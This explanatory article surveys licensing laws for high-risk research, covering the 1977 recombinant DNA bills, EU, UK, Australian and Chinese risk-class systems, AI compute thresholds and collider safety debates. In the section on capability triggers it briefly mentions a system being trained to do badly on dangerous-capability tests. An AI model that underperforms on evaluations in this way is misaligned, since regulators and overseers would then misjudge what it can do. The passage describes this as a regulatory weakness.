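# Licensing high-risk research and technology projects by risk class

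## What a licensing law for dangerous research is

A licensing law for dangerous research forbids certain projects unless a public agency has first authorised them. The authorisation is called a licence or, in some statutes, a permit, and working without one is illegal even if the work harms nobody. Governments already license nuclear power stations this way, and some license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Newer proposals would extend the rule to AI, or to any technology that could cause harm on a very large scale. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

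The core of a licensing law can be a single clause. In 1977 the US Senate considered a bill, S. 1217, on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Under its main section, "no person may possess or engage in the production of recombinant DNA" unless the work met federal safety standards, took place in a licensed facility and belonged to a registered project. Norman Latker sent the bill to university patent offices with a government circular, *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*. He called the bill precedent-setting because researchers would have to register before they started, whether their funding was public or private.

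Laws of this kind usually sort projects into risk classes, which are legal categories based on assessed risk. A project's class determines how much scrutiny it gets and which duties apply. A harmless experiment may need no licence, while an applicant proposing a dangerous experiment may have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the specific activity is acceptably safe. Under the strict form, which scholars call approval regulation, the activity is barred until a regulator has judged the applicant's evidence.

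### Bans, notification, standards and liability

A legislature worried about a line of research can also ban it. A ban spares officials from judging individual projects, but it works poorly when the same organisms serve both vaccines and weapons, so the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits agents by type, quantity and purpose. A ban also does not reveal who is breaking it. Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, considers the lack of any real compliance mechanism the convention's biggest weakness: the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after the treaty to about 65,000 staff at its peak, many of them in nominally civilian facilities. A licensing law would hardly have stopped a government that ran the programme itself, so the case is stronger evidence against bans without inspection than against bans in general.

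Notification is much less demanding. The researcher tells the agency about a project and may then go ahead, either at once or after a waiting period. The agency cannot refuse, but knowing who is doing what helps it trace accidents and notice trends. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, describes a 1980 Senate bill that would have required only notification, and only from laboratories outside the existing federal guidelines, but Congress took no action on it.

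Mandatory standards set rules for how to do the work but let anyone begin it. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a House proposal of this type. For two years, it would have required every laboratory in the country to follow the safety rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, enforced by inspections, civil fines of $5,000 and court injunctions. Standards work against hazards that people understand well enough to write rules for. They do little about dangers that the rules don't anticipate, and an inspector may arrive after the experiment. Product-safety law reduces this last problem through conformity assessment, in which the maker or an accredited body checks a product before it goes on sale.

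Finally, liability lets people act and makes them pay for any damage they cause. Two bills of February 1977, from Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger, would have imposed strict liability for injuries from recombinant DNA, so victims would not have had to prove fault. They would still have had to prove what made them ill, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) pointed out, and courts would have had to decide who belonged to the injured class and how to divide the award. The threat of a lawsuit may make a laboratory more careful, but it is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what the laboratory and its insurer can pay, and no deterrent when a disaster would leave no one to bring a claim.

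A licensing law requires an agency to review a project before it starts and allows the agency to refuse it. This depends on people applying and on the agency judging well. A licence can also make it harder to hold a laboratory liable for harm. The Environmental Law Reporter noted that under S. 1217, a licensed laboratory could have cited its licence as evidence that its work was not "hazardous" and asked the court to apply a more lenient test, perhaps negligence.

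### Why control the project before it starts

The argument for prior control is that some harms may be impossible to correct afterwards. Most regulation tolerates some failure, because engineers learn from it and courts compensate the victims. An organism that escapes and reproduces may leave no chance to do either, and human extinction would leave none. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote of the "awesome irreversibility" of altering the gene pool, and the Environmental Law Reporter concluded that even the best system of regulation becomes moot once a recombinant molecule breaches containment.

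Some research is also dangerous before anyone applies the results. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) gives the example of a remote possibility that a particle collider could set off a chain reaction that destroys the Earth. If the risk exists at all, the experiment creates it, so a regulator who waited for a product would act too late. Parson sees no evident way to limit the risk except to stop or restrict the research. The essay also suggests that licensing will work less well for pathogen research than for colliders. Colliders are so large and expensive that the public already controls the decision to build one, whereas the skills for engineering a pathogen are cheap, widespread and bound up with useful medicine.

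The drawback is that licensing can also stop work that was safe all along, and it burdens every safe project in the class. Recombinant DNA is the best-documented example, even though the United States never licensed it. NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 for the research it funded. Fredrickson, the agency's director at the time, writes in his memoir, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. Investigators particularly resented having to get NIH approval for every change to a project already under way. In July 1981 NIH exempted experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that served as the host in about 80% of all studies, as Johnson reports. Most of the field had therefore worked for five years under rules that NIH came to think unnecessary. These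 were guidelines, which an agency can amend faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

Rules of this kind also change what people study and how. Herbert Boyer, a founder of the biotechnology company Genentech, wanted bacteria to produce human insulin, but cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory of the highest security grade. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how he contracted chemists to build an artificial gene instead, which bypassed the guidelines. Because this worked, the case is weak evidence that rules cause research to be lost, and better evidence that people can easily avoid a rule that names a particular technique. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the industry around Boston, describes some firms that came to prefer known regulations to evasion.

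Nobody in 1976 had the evidence that was available in 1981. Fredrickson thought the initial caution had led to "dangerous overreaction", but he still held that uncertainty about a risk is a compelling reason for caution and that scientists should respond the same way next time. If he is right, the practical question is how fast the rules can loosen once evidence comes in. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review and updating as the default for new technologies, on the grounds that regulators start with little information and that regulation itself can do harm. The two-year limit in the House proposal was an early version of this idea. Periodic review suits risks that emerge gradually, but it helps less when the first clear evidence of a risk would be the catastrophe itself. For such risks, the paper suggests that regulators specify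 the extreme outcomes in advance and plan around scenarios.

### Model laws

Legislators can draft such a statute from scratch or start from a model law, a template for legislatures to adopt or adapt. A model law has no legal force of its own. Regional parliaments, scholars and advocacy groups write them. For example, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a Responsible AI Act for the US Congress in 2024.

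Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* illustrates how a model law comes about. Parlatino, an assembly of Latin American and Caribbean legislators based in Panama, had been working on a model law on "neurorights", such as mental privacy. Its drafters concluded that the two main threats to these rights were AI and brain-computer interfaces. In September 2023, at a summit in Montevideo, Parlatino's committee on education and science voted unanimously to prepare a model law on AI. The drafting team included members of the Uruguayan and Cuban parliaments, UNESCO science staff and academics from Panama and Barcelona.

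The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (IPA CIS) does similar work for a group of post-Soviet countries. Its science and education commission approved a draft model law on AI in March 2025 and sent it on towards a plenary session. According to IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025), the draft is meant to give member countries common terms and principles and provides for state support to bring AI into industry and everyday life. A model law may therefore promote a technology as well as restrain it.

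Both texts deal with AI. A template for licensing dangerous projects in every field, with existential risk as a separate class, would be a larger undertaking, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one.

### From the recombinant DNA bills to Posner's review board

The idea of licensing research reached the US Congress because of a gap in the NIH guidelines. At a conference in 1973, scientists themselves had raised the concern that the new techniques might accidentally turn a harmless organism into an infectious one. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences then asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended containment measures graded by hypothetical risk. The NIH guidelines followed that scheme, prohibiting some experiments and assigning others to one of four levels of physical containment,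 from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, an isolated facility with negative air pressure.

But NIH could bind only the people it funded. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own research. Private companies could still ignore them, though most complied voluntarily. Existing statutes did not close the gap, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The workplace safety act did not cover state employers or the self-employed, and the toxic substances act exempted scientific experiments. The power to control communicable disease required a finding that recombinant organisms could make people ill, which was open to argument.

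Members of the 1977–78 Congress submitted twelve bills to regulate the research, with proposals ranging from a moratorium to licensing. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced S. 1217 for the administration on 1 April 1977 and immediately questioned it. He asked, among other things, whether the government should grant a licence only if satisfied that the work would protect the researchers, the environment and the surrounding community, and whether people from outside biomedical research should have a say. He then rewrote the bill. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported that the new version would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists, with local committees to approve research proposals. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile magazine article of the time, adds that the commission would have licensed facilities and sent out inspectors,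 and that violators would have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day.

Biologists opposed the bill. The microbiologist Harlyn Halvorson complained that the local committees would "delegate too much authority to lay people", and 137 participants in that summer's Gordon Conference, the annual meeting where the worries had first surfaced, signed a letter to Congress against it. The timing also hurt the bill. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, observed that it was advancing just as several of the people who first raised the alarm were becoming convinced that the work was safe.

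No bill reached the floor of either house. Fredrickson links the failure to the scientists' appeals to Congress. Zimmerman, writing for the House subcommittee that drafted the interim bill, attributes it to scientists misunderstanding administrative law and to the many procedural amendments. He insists that nobody had disputed the safety standards themselves. Both men had a stake in the outcome, and their explanations are compatible. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a similar failure in West Germany, where a federal attempt at a genetic engineering law collapsed in 1980 after fierce resistance from the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation.

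Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, revived the idea in 2004 without tying it to one technology. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* covered asteroids, collider accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Slate's *Risky Business*, it proposed a federal review board that would forbid any scientific research posing an "undue risk" to human survival. The book also called for a science court, which *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) describes as a tribunal of scientifically trained judges sitting without juries. Stone notes that Posner offered his policy proposals as hypotheticals for discussion, not for immediate action.

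The two episodes differ most over who should decide. Kennedy wanted a lay majority because he thought the public should weigh such risks. Posner trusted experts, and Slate's reviewer objected that only political negotiation can resolve people's disagreements about risk. The word "undue" makes that objection harder to dismiss, since a board would need a way to decide how much risk is too much. Posner favoured cost-benefit analysis, but Parson found that defensible changes to the figures in Posner's collider example reversed the answer.

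### The parts of a licensing law

S. 1217 never became law, but the April 1977 text already contained, in rough form, the six parts that any such statute needs.

| Part | What it settles | In S. 1217 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which fact brings a project under the law, such as a listed organism, a measured capability or the amount of computation that goes into training an AI model | Producing or possessing recombinant DNA |
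| Class | How much scrutiny applies, and which duties | Exemptions for work without significant risk; NIH guidelines, with their containment levels, as interim standards |
| Assessment | Who judges the risk, and on what evidence | The health secretary, on information from the facility |
| Decision | Whether the agency grants, limits or refuses the licence | A licence if the work will meet the standards and any extra conditions |
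| Supervision | How the agency follows the work afterwards | Inspections, samples and compulsory records |
| Enforcement | What happens to people who break the conditions or never apply | Suspension, restriction or loss of the licence after a chance to be heard, and penalties |

Lawyers call the extra conditions in the fourth row licence conditions. They are binding requirements attached to a licence, and a holder who breaches them can be penalised or lose the licence.

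The bill licensed facilities but required only registration for individual projects. The secretary had to register any project once the applicant supplied the required information, so for individual experiments the bill required little more than notification. That arrangement suits hazards that a well-run facility can contain. When the danger depends on what a particular team intends to make, the agency has to judge the project itself, and the law must first specify which projects need that review.

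## Which projects need permission, and in which risk class

Every licensing law sorts projects twice, first by a trigger that determines whether they need permission and then by risk class. Both steps usually happen before the work starts, so whoever does the sorting has to predict what a project will produce. Governments have sorted research on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) this way for decades, and their laws show most of the choices involved in writing a broader licensing law.

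### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger for requiring a licence is a list of named items. A laboratory can check its freezer against the US select agent list, which names dangerous pathogens and toxins, and know at once whether the law applies. But a list includes only recognised dangers, so a newly made organism isn't covered until officials add it. A list can also be too broad, because one name may cover harmless strains as well as deadly ones. People can also avoid a named category, as Boyer did with his artificial insulin gene.

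Legislators who worry about unknown dangers can define the regulated activity in general terms. Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 covers "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic material". Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, calls this a process trigger, because the law applies as soon as someone uses gene technology. A product trigger would depend on the characteristics of the finished organism. The Australian government kept the Act's definitions broad so that new techniques would not make them obsolete.

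A process trigger is easy to apply before an experiment, when nobody knows the organism's characteristics yet. However, it covers a scientist who makes a tiny, harmless change by gene editing but not one who makes an organism more dangerous by selective breeding. People also disagree about which techniques it should cover. An Australian review from 2016 to 2019 proposed exempting organisms modified with SDN-1, a form of gene editing in which an enzyme cuts the DNA and the cell repairs the break unaided. The Greens, a minority party, objected that organic farmers would find it harder to guarantee GMO-free markets. A process trigger also gives companies a reason to choose an unregulated technique, even if a regulated one would be no riskier.

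A third option is to base the requirement on the amount of an input. Slides from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026) describe a rule under which scientists may grow certain low-risk organisms without telling the regulator if each vessel holds less than 25 litres, but must notify it above that volume. Volume is easy to check, and a bigger vessel can spill more. But volume is a poor measure of how dangerous the contents are, so the limit catches large batches of something harmless and would miss a small batch of something lethal if other rules did not cover it. The limit is also easy to stay under, since scientists could grow 240 litres in ten 24-litre vessels. That may not matter if the concern is a single spill, but it would if the concern were the total stock.

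Finally, the law can apply once a test shows that a project has produced a dangerous capability, such as a virus that spreads through the air or an AI model that can plan a cyberattack. This trigger is the closest to the danger itself, but it can come too late. Someone has to make the virus before anyone can measure how it spreads, and by then the experiment that needed a licence is over. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, or pick up abilities that appear only under artificial conditions. A developer can manipulate the result by choosing which version to test or by training a system to do badly on the test. Regulators can avoid the timing problem by asking what a project is likely to be able to do, but that means relying on predictions again.

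### The four classes in the EU and the United Kingdom

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms* (2009) covers work in which barriers keep modified micro-organisms away from people and the environment. It combines a general definition, covering genetic changes that do not occur naturally by mating or recombination, with lists of techniques that do and do not count. It also exempts listed types of micro-organism that meet safety criteria.

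The person responsible for the work, whom the directive calls the user, chooses the class. The user assesses the risks to human health and the environment, then works out which of four levels of containment would control them. Work that needs level 1 containment is class 1 (no or negligible risk), and so on up to class 4 (high risk). The United Kingdom applies the same scheme through *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014*, under its workplace safety agency, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

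In both systems, a laboratory must notify the authority before it first uses its premises for this work. After that, class 1 projects need no further notification, though the laboratory must keep its risk assessments. A large proportion of contained-use work falls in this class, according to HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?*.

A laboratory must notify the authority of each class 2 project. If the site has never done class 2 work, the laboratory must wait 45 days and may then start unless the authority has objected. At a site with previous class 2 work, EU laboratories may start immediately after notifying, while British ones must wait for HSE to acknowledge the notification, which it has to do within 10 working days.

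Work in classes 3 and 4 may not start without the authority's written consent, which is in effect a licence. The authority has 90 days to decide, or 45 if it has already cleared the site for work of that class. In Britain it must also consider comments that anyone sends within the first 30 days, and it may attach conditions. The procedure is the same for both classes, though they require different laboratories.

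Very few projects need consent. Austria reported 217 new notifications between June 2009 and June 2014 in a European Commission compilation of national reports: 74 in class 1, 137 in class 2, six in class 3 and none in class 4. Only the six class 3 projects needed consent. They made up under 3% of notifications, and an even smaller share of all projects, because most class 1 work is not notified. Austria is one small country, but its figures show how risk classes let an agency spend its time on the few projects that need consent.

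Containment levels work well as a measure of accident risk but less well as a measure of misuse risk. HSE's *GMOs and the law* describes the classification as independent of the purpose of the work, so a project whose results would help someone build a weapon can be in a low class if its organisms are easy to contain. The scheme also depends on standard levels of laboratory containment, which modified animals and plants don't fit. The British regulations do not sort these organisms into classes. The only test is whether the organism poses more risk to people than its unmodified parent. If it does, the laboratory must notify HSE and wait 45 days.

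### Australia's Gene Technology Act

Australia bans all "dealings" with GMOs except those in categories the Act allows. Dealings include making, breeding, supplying and possessing GMOs. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR) lists the categories in *Types of GMO dealings*.

Exempt dealings pose a very low risk and must stay in containment. Regulations list them, and a biosafety committee at the researcher's institution will usually confirm that a project qualifies. Notifiable low risk dealings also appear on a list. The committee must assess them before they start, and the work must take place in a facility the Regulator has certified or approved. Projects that fit neither list need a licence. Typical examples are contained work with disease-causing organisms or with genes for toxins, and all releases into the environment, such as field trials. According to OGTR, the Regulator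 has 90 working days (about four months) to decide on contained work.

According to the OGTR, the Regulator assesses licensed dealings, but the institution's committee does most of the assessment for the lower categories. Regulators expect such committees to have at least one outside member, but the committees still belong to institutions that want the research to go ahead. Yusoff instead describes every dealing as needing the Regulator's approval, and recommends the Act as a model for AI law partly because it centralises risk assessment in an independent regulator.

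*Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, proposes replacing these categories with four main routes: non-notifiable dealings, notifiable dealings, permits and licences. A permit would be a faster kind of licence, with standard conditions, for work that the Regulator already understands, such as field trials of familiar crops. The department's slides give 30 working days for the assessment. Some work that now needs a licence would need only notification, including the commercial supply of veterinary vaccines that another agency has authorised.

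Most, but not all, of these changes reduce scrutiny. The proposal would give the Regulator 400 working days, more than a year and a half, to decide whether to allow the release of gene drive organisms. These organisms carry a genetic change that their offspring are unusually likely to inherit, so it can spread through a wild population.

### China's Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, based on potential harm to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment (*Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, China Daily, 2020). These criteria are broader than the European test, which leaves out economic damage. Government ministries write the classification standards and lists, and researchers must identify the class of their own work and watch for changes in the risk.

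High-risk and medium-risk projects need a risk assessment, a plan for controlling the risks and an emergency plan. Only legal entities established in China may carry them out, which rules out individuals working alone. The projects also need either approval, which is a licence, or a filing with the authorities, which is a form of notification. These articles do not specify which projects need which. A separate article prohibits biotechnology activities that may threaten public health or biodiversity. Read literally, it would ban much of the high-risk class.

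How strict the law is therefore depends on the ministries' lists. Two months after the law passed, they had not published the catalogue, according to Covington's *China Enacts Biosecurity Law* (2020). The science ministry had classed biotechnology research by risk in 2017, but according to Zhou's *Biosafety Law*, its measures ranked too low in the legal hierarchy to require approval or filing.

Chinese regulations in force since 1 May 2026, summarised in Xinhua's *《生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例》公布* (2025), require hospitals to file clinical research on new biomedical technologies with the national health department. The department evaluates the research after the filing and can stop it. Using the technology in ordinary treatment requires approval. This arrangement would be wrong for research that is dangerous in itself, because it lets experiments start on notification alone.

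The table compares who has to do what before work begins.

| Law | Class | Duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK, contained use | Class 1 | Notify the premises once, keep risk assessments | The user |
| | Class 2 | Notify each project, wait 45 days at a new site | The user, unless the authority objects |
| | Classes 3 and 4 | Notify and obtain written consent | The authority |
| Australia, current law | Exempt | Stay within listed criteria, no release | Usually confirmed by the institution's committee |
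| | Notifiable low risk | Committee assessment, certified or approved facility, notification | The institution's committee |
| | On the GMO Register | Follow any conditions on the register | The Regulator, when it adds the entry |
| | Licensed | Apply, with a risk assessment | The Regulator |
| | Emergency | Follow the conditions of the emergency order | The minister, for up to six months at a time |
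| China, biotechnology research | Low risk | Identify the class, follow national safety rules | The researcher, using the ministries' lists |
| | Medium and high risk | Assess risks, prepare plans, obtain approval or file | The authorities where approval is required |

Drafters in other fields have copied the basic idea. The Center for AI Policy's draft Responsible AI Act has four tiers, and medical-device law and the EU's AI Act similarly grade products by risk.

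### Why a fixed compute threshold stops working

AI has no equivalent of the four containment levels, so licensing proposals often rely on a measure of input instead, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training begins, and very large amounts require expensive data centres that are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

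Suppose a law requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 operations, because models trained with that much compute have abilities that worry the legislature. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, a developer who wants the same abilities *t* years later needs only 10^26 / 6^*t* operations.

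| Years after the law | Operations needed for the same capability | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.5% |

After two years, a developer could reproduce the model that prompted the law with less than 3% of the compute at which the law applies. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same model would need 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, still far below the threshold.

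This problem has already occurred. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (the most capable general-purpose AI at the time). A 10^26 trigger would have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so an agency would need the developer's own records to enforce the threshold.

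One remedy is to lower the threshold every year. This makes sense if the legislature fears a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. The threshold then has to fall as fast as efficiency improves, and the law will reach more and smaller developers each year. If the legislature wants to supervise only the few leading companies, it would do better to define the class relative to the most capable models of the day. But older capabilities would then leave the licensed class as they become common, even if they are as dangerous as before.

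Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or by improving an existing model in several steps that each fall below the threshold. As with the 25-litre threshold, the law has to define what counts toward the total. Counting all the compute used to produce a model, including the compute used to train any model whose outputs it learned from, would close part of the gap but make the total harder to calculate and easier to dispute.

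Compute is still useful, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but it works better as a first filter than as the final test. A law could require developers to notify the agency of any project above a fairly low amount of compute, and then use measured capabilities to decide which of those projects need a licence. The compute threshold would miss a small project with an unexpected ability, so developers would also have to report dangerous test results to the agency.

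### Who pays for a wrong class

Putting a project in too high a class delays the researcher. In Australia, a licence for contained work can mean waiting four months longer than for a notifiable dealing. The public may also lose a useful result, but researchers are affected first and have every reason to complain. When a project is in too low a class, the risk falls mainly on laboratory staff, neighbours and, in the worst case, everyone else, and they usually don't know about the mistake.

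A simple model shows how cautious the choice between two risk classes should be. Suppose a project belongs in the higher class with probability *p*. Choosing the higher class unnecessarily causes a loss of *D* from delay. Choosing the lower class wrongly causes an expected loss of *L* from harm that closer scrutiny would have prevented. The higher class is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *D*, the higher class is better whenever *p* exceeds 1%.

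The EU directive reflects this reasoning by requiring the user to apply the stricter protective measures when the class is in doubt, unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies less. But *L* includes only the harm that scrutiny would have prevented. If the agency's experts would also have overlooked the danger, the higher class delays the project without making it safer.

Letting researchers choose the risk class makes sense because they know the project best, but they also gain the most from a low class. The directive partly corrects for this by requiring the authority to check the class in each notification. The authority can ask the user to change the class and can hold up the work in the meantime. The class of notified work can never be confidential, so outsiders can see how a laboratory has rated its own project.

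These checks are weakest against the most serious mistake, which is putting a high-risk project in the lowest class. Under the British regulations, a specialist safety committee must advise on the risk assessment if it puts the project in class 2 or above. For class 1, advice from one qualified person is enough, and the laboratory need not notify the project once the site is registered. A researcher who wrongly puts a class 3 project in class 1 therefore avoids the committee, the notification and the consent. HSE can still discover the error, though possibly too late, because its inspectors may examine class 1 work and the laboratory must keep its risk assessments for ten years after the work ends. A stronger design would send a random sample of the lowest-class assessments to the agency before work starts.

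### Changing a class, and projects that fit none

A project's class can become wrong when the project changes or scientists learn something new about the risk. EU users must review their assessments periodically, and must do so immediately if the containment is no longer adequate or new knowledge casts doubt on the assessment. In Britain, a laboratory must tell HSE at once about any change that could significantly affect the risk. If the change moves the work into another class that requires notification, the laboratory must submit a new notification. When HSE asks for further information about a project already under way, the laboratory must stop the work and may only store or destroy the organisms until it gets written approval.

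Classes can also become less strict as experience accumulates. The Australian Regulator can move a licensed GMO onto a public register once it is satisfied that anyone can work with it safely without a licence holder's oversight. Others then do not have to repeat the evidence that the first applicant paid for.

Changing the legal definition of a class takes much longer. Australia's current reform began with a review in 2017. The government released a draft bill in September 2024, but Parliament had still not received it when consultation on the accompanying regulations closed on 1 May 2026, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*. At a sixfold decline per year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would have fallen nearly twentyfold in those 20 months. Under the proposed Australian system,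 which is meant to avoid such delays, Parliament would set the framework in the Act, the government would describe the classes in regulations, and the Regulator would adjust technical details in rules. Only the rules could change quickly enough for a compute threshold.

If only listed projects need permission, a project that nobody foresaw is legal until someone lists it. Australia instead requires a licence for any dealing that fits no other category. The reform would keep this default and add a category of "designated dealings", which could never use the easier routes even if they seemed to match the description of a lower class. Examples include work with gene drive organisms and work with an animal whose modification enables it to give rise to infectious agents.

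The reform would also define a "novel" GMO as one with a novel parent organism or a novel trait. CropLife Australia (2026), which represents the crop biotechnology and pesticide industry, objects that the designated and novelty categories could include low-risk organisms without a clear risk-based reason. The group has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but it has a point about novelty, which measures how little is known about an organism, not how dangerous it is. Still, the proposed consequences are modest. For a general release outside containment, novelty would lead to public consultation and extend the decision period from 150 to 200 working days, unless the GMO is a medicine. Ten extra weeks seem reasonable for a first assessment of an unfamiliar organism, and the Regulator could later drop the requirement for similar organisms.

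Researchers who are unsure how the rules apply to their project may prefer a formal decision to relying on a default. The EU directive lets applicants request one for class 2 work that they could lawfully begin at once, and the authority must answer within 45 days. A wider law could offer the same option for any unclassified project, which would give researchers legal certainty and let the agency learn about new kinds of work early.

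Australia can require a licence by default because its law covers only gene technology. A statute for all dangerous technologies would not have that limit, so the same default would require a licence for every experiment that nobody had thought to exempt. To keep ordinary research out, drafters would need a general criterion for which projects the law covers, such as a credible route to mass death. Researchers and officials would have to judge whether an unfamiliar project met it, often with no record of accidents to learn from.

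## Assessing a risk of human extinction

Regulators usually estimate a risk by studying past accidents or testing parts until they fail. Neither method works for human extinction, which has never happened and nobody would survive to study. An agency deciding whether to license a project that could cause extinction can only examine theoretical arguments about what might go wrong. Experts may dispute those arguments, and the people who understand them best often work on the project or hope to use its results.

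All these difficulties arose in the dispute over particle colliders, machines that smash atomic nuclei or their components together at almost the speed of light. Critics feared that two colliders might destroy the Earth. One was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state started in 2000. The other was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that belongs to the European laboratory CERN. The laboratories commissioned their own safety reviews, and no outside agency had to approve them.

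### The feared disasters and the safety reports

The RHIC debate centred on strangelets. Ordinary nuclei contain up and down quarks, and a strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter that also contains strange quarks. Parson explains that a dangerous strangelet would have to be stable and negatively charged, and stay that way as it grew. It would then fuse with nearby nuclei and convert them into strange matter until the Earth had shrunk to a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely.

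At the LHC, critics worried more about microscopic black holes that might swallow the planet. Some also feared magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which might start a runaway reaction. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes another possibility, in which a collision tips empty space into a lower energy state and the change spreads outwards at the speed of light.

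The physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Many of them have more energy than any collider can produce. But the debris from a cosmic-ray strike flies on at high speed and may pass through matter harmlessly, while a head-on collision in a machine can leave slow debris that has time to react. A CERN team therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any dangerous strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how many such strangelets there can be. The team concluded that the risk from RHIC was below 1 in 500 million per year.

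In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so people would see an intact Earth and Moon even if such disasters destroyed most planets. By then, RHIC had run for five years on a safety case with this flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw using a model of when planets form, and estimated that the risk from accelerators was below 1 in a trillion per year.

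The argument that particle colliders would not create dangerous black holes has changed over time. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis in law, quotes the legal scholar Eric Johnson's history of the argument. In 1999, physicists argued that no foreseeable collider had enough energy to make a black hole. Theorists then showed that the Large Hadron Collider might make them if space has hidden dimensions. The new safety argument was that tiny black holes evaporate, but a respected theorist later questioned whether they do.

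In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. Several independent theories imply that the black holes would decay. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. CERN's safety group reported the same year that there was "no basis for any concerns".

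The 2008 case was much stronger than the 1999 one because it did not depend on a single theory. A critic can point out that the physicists kept their conclusion and replaced the reasons for it, but scientists also do this when their conclusion is right and their first arguments were weak. An agency would have needed to see the arguments to tell the two cases apart, because the conclusions hardly changed.

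According to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicists also never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, though Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^-40. Johnson objects that such a figure means little because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate.

### Why *Sancho* failed

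In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They sued CERN, two US agencies that had helped pay for the machine, and the American laboratory Fermilab. They relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. They also invoked the European precautionary principle, and they wanted four to six months to look for errors in CERN's forthcoming safety report.

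Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the United States had paid $531 million, about 9% of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Gillmor ruled that this was too little money and control to make the LHC a major federal action, so the court had no jurisdiction. The European documents were not part of US law. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process.

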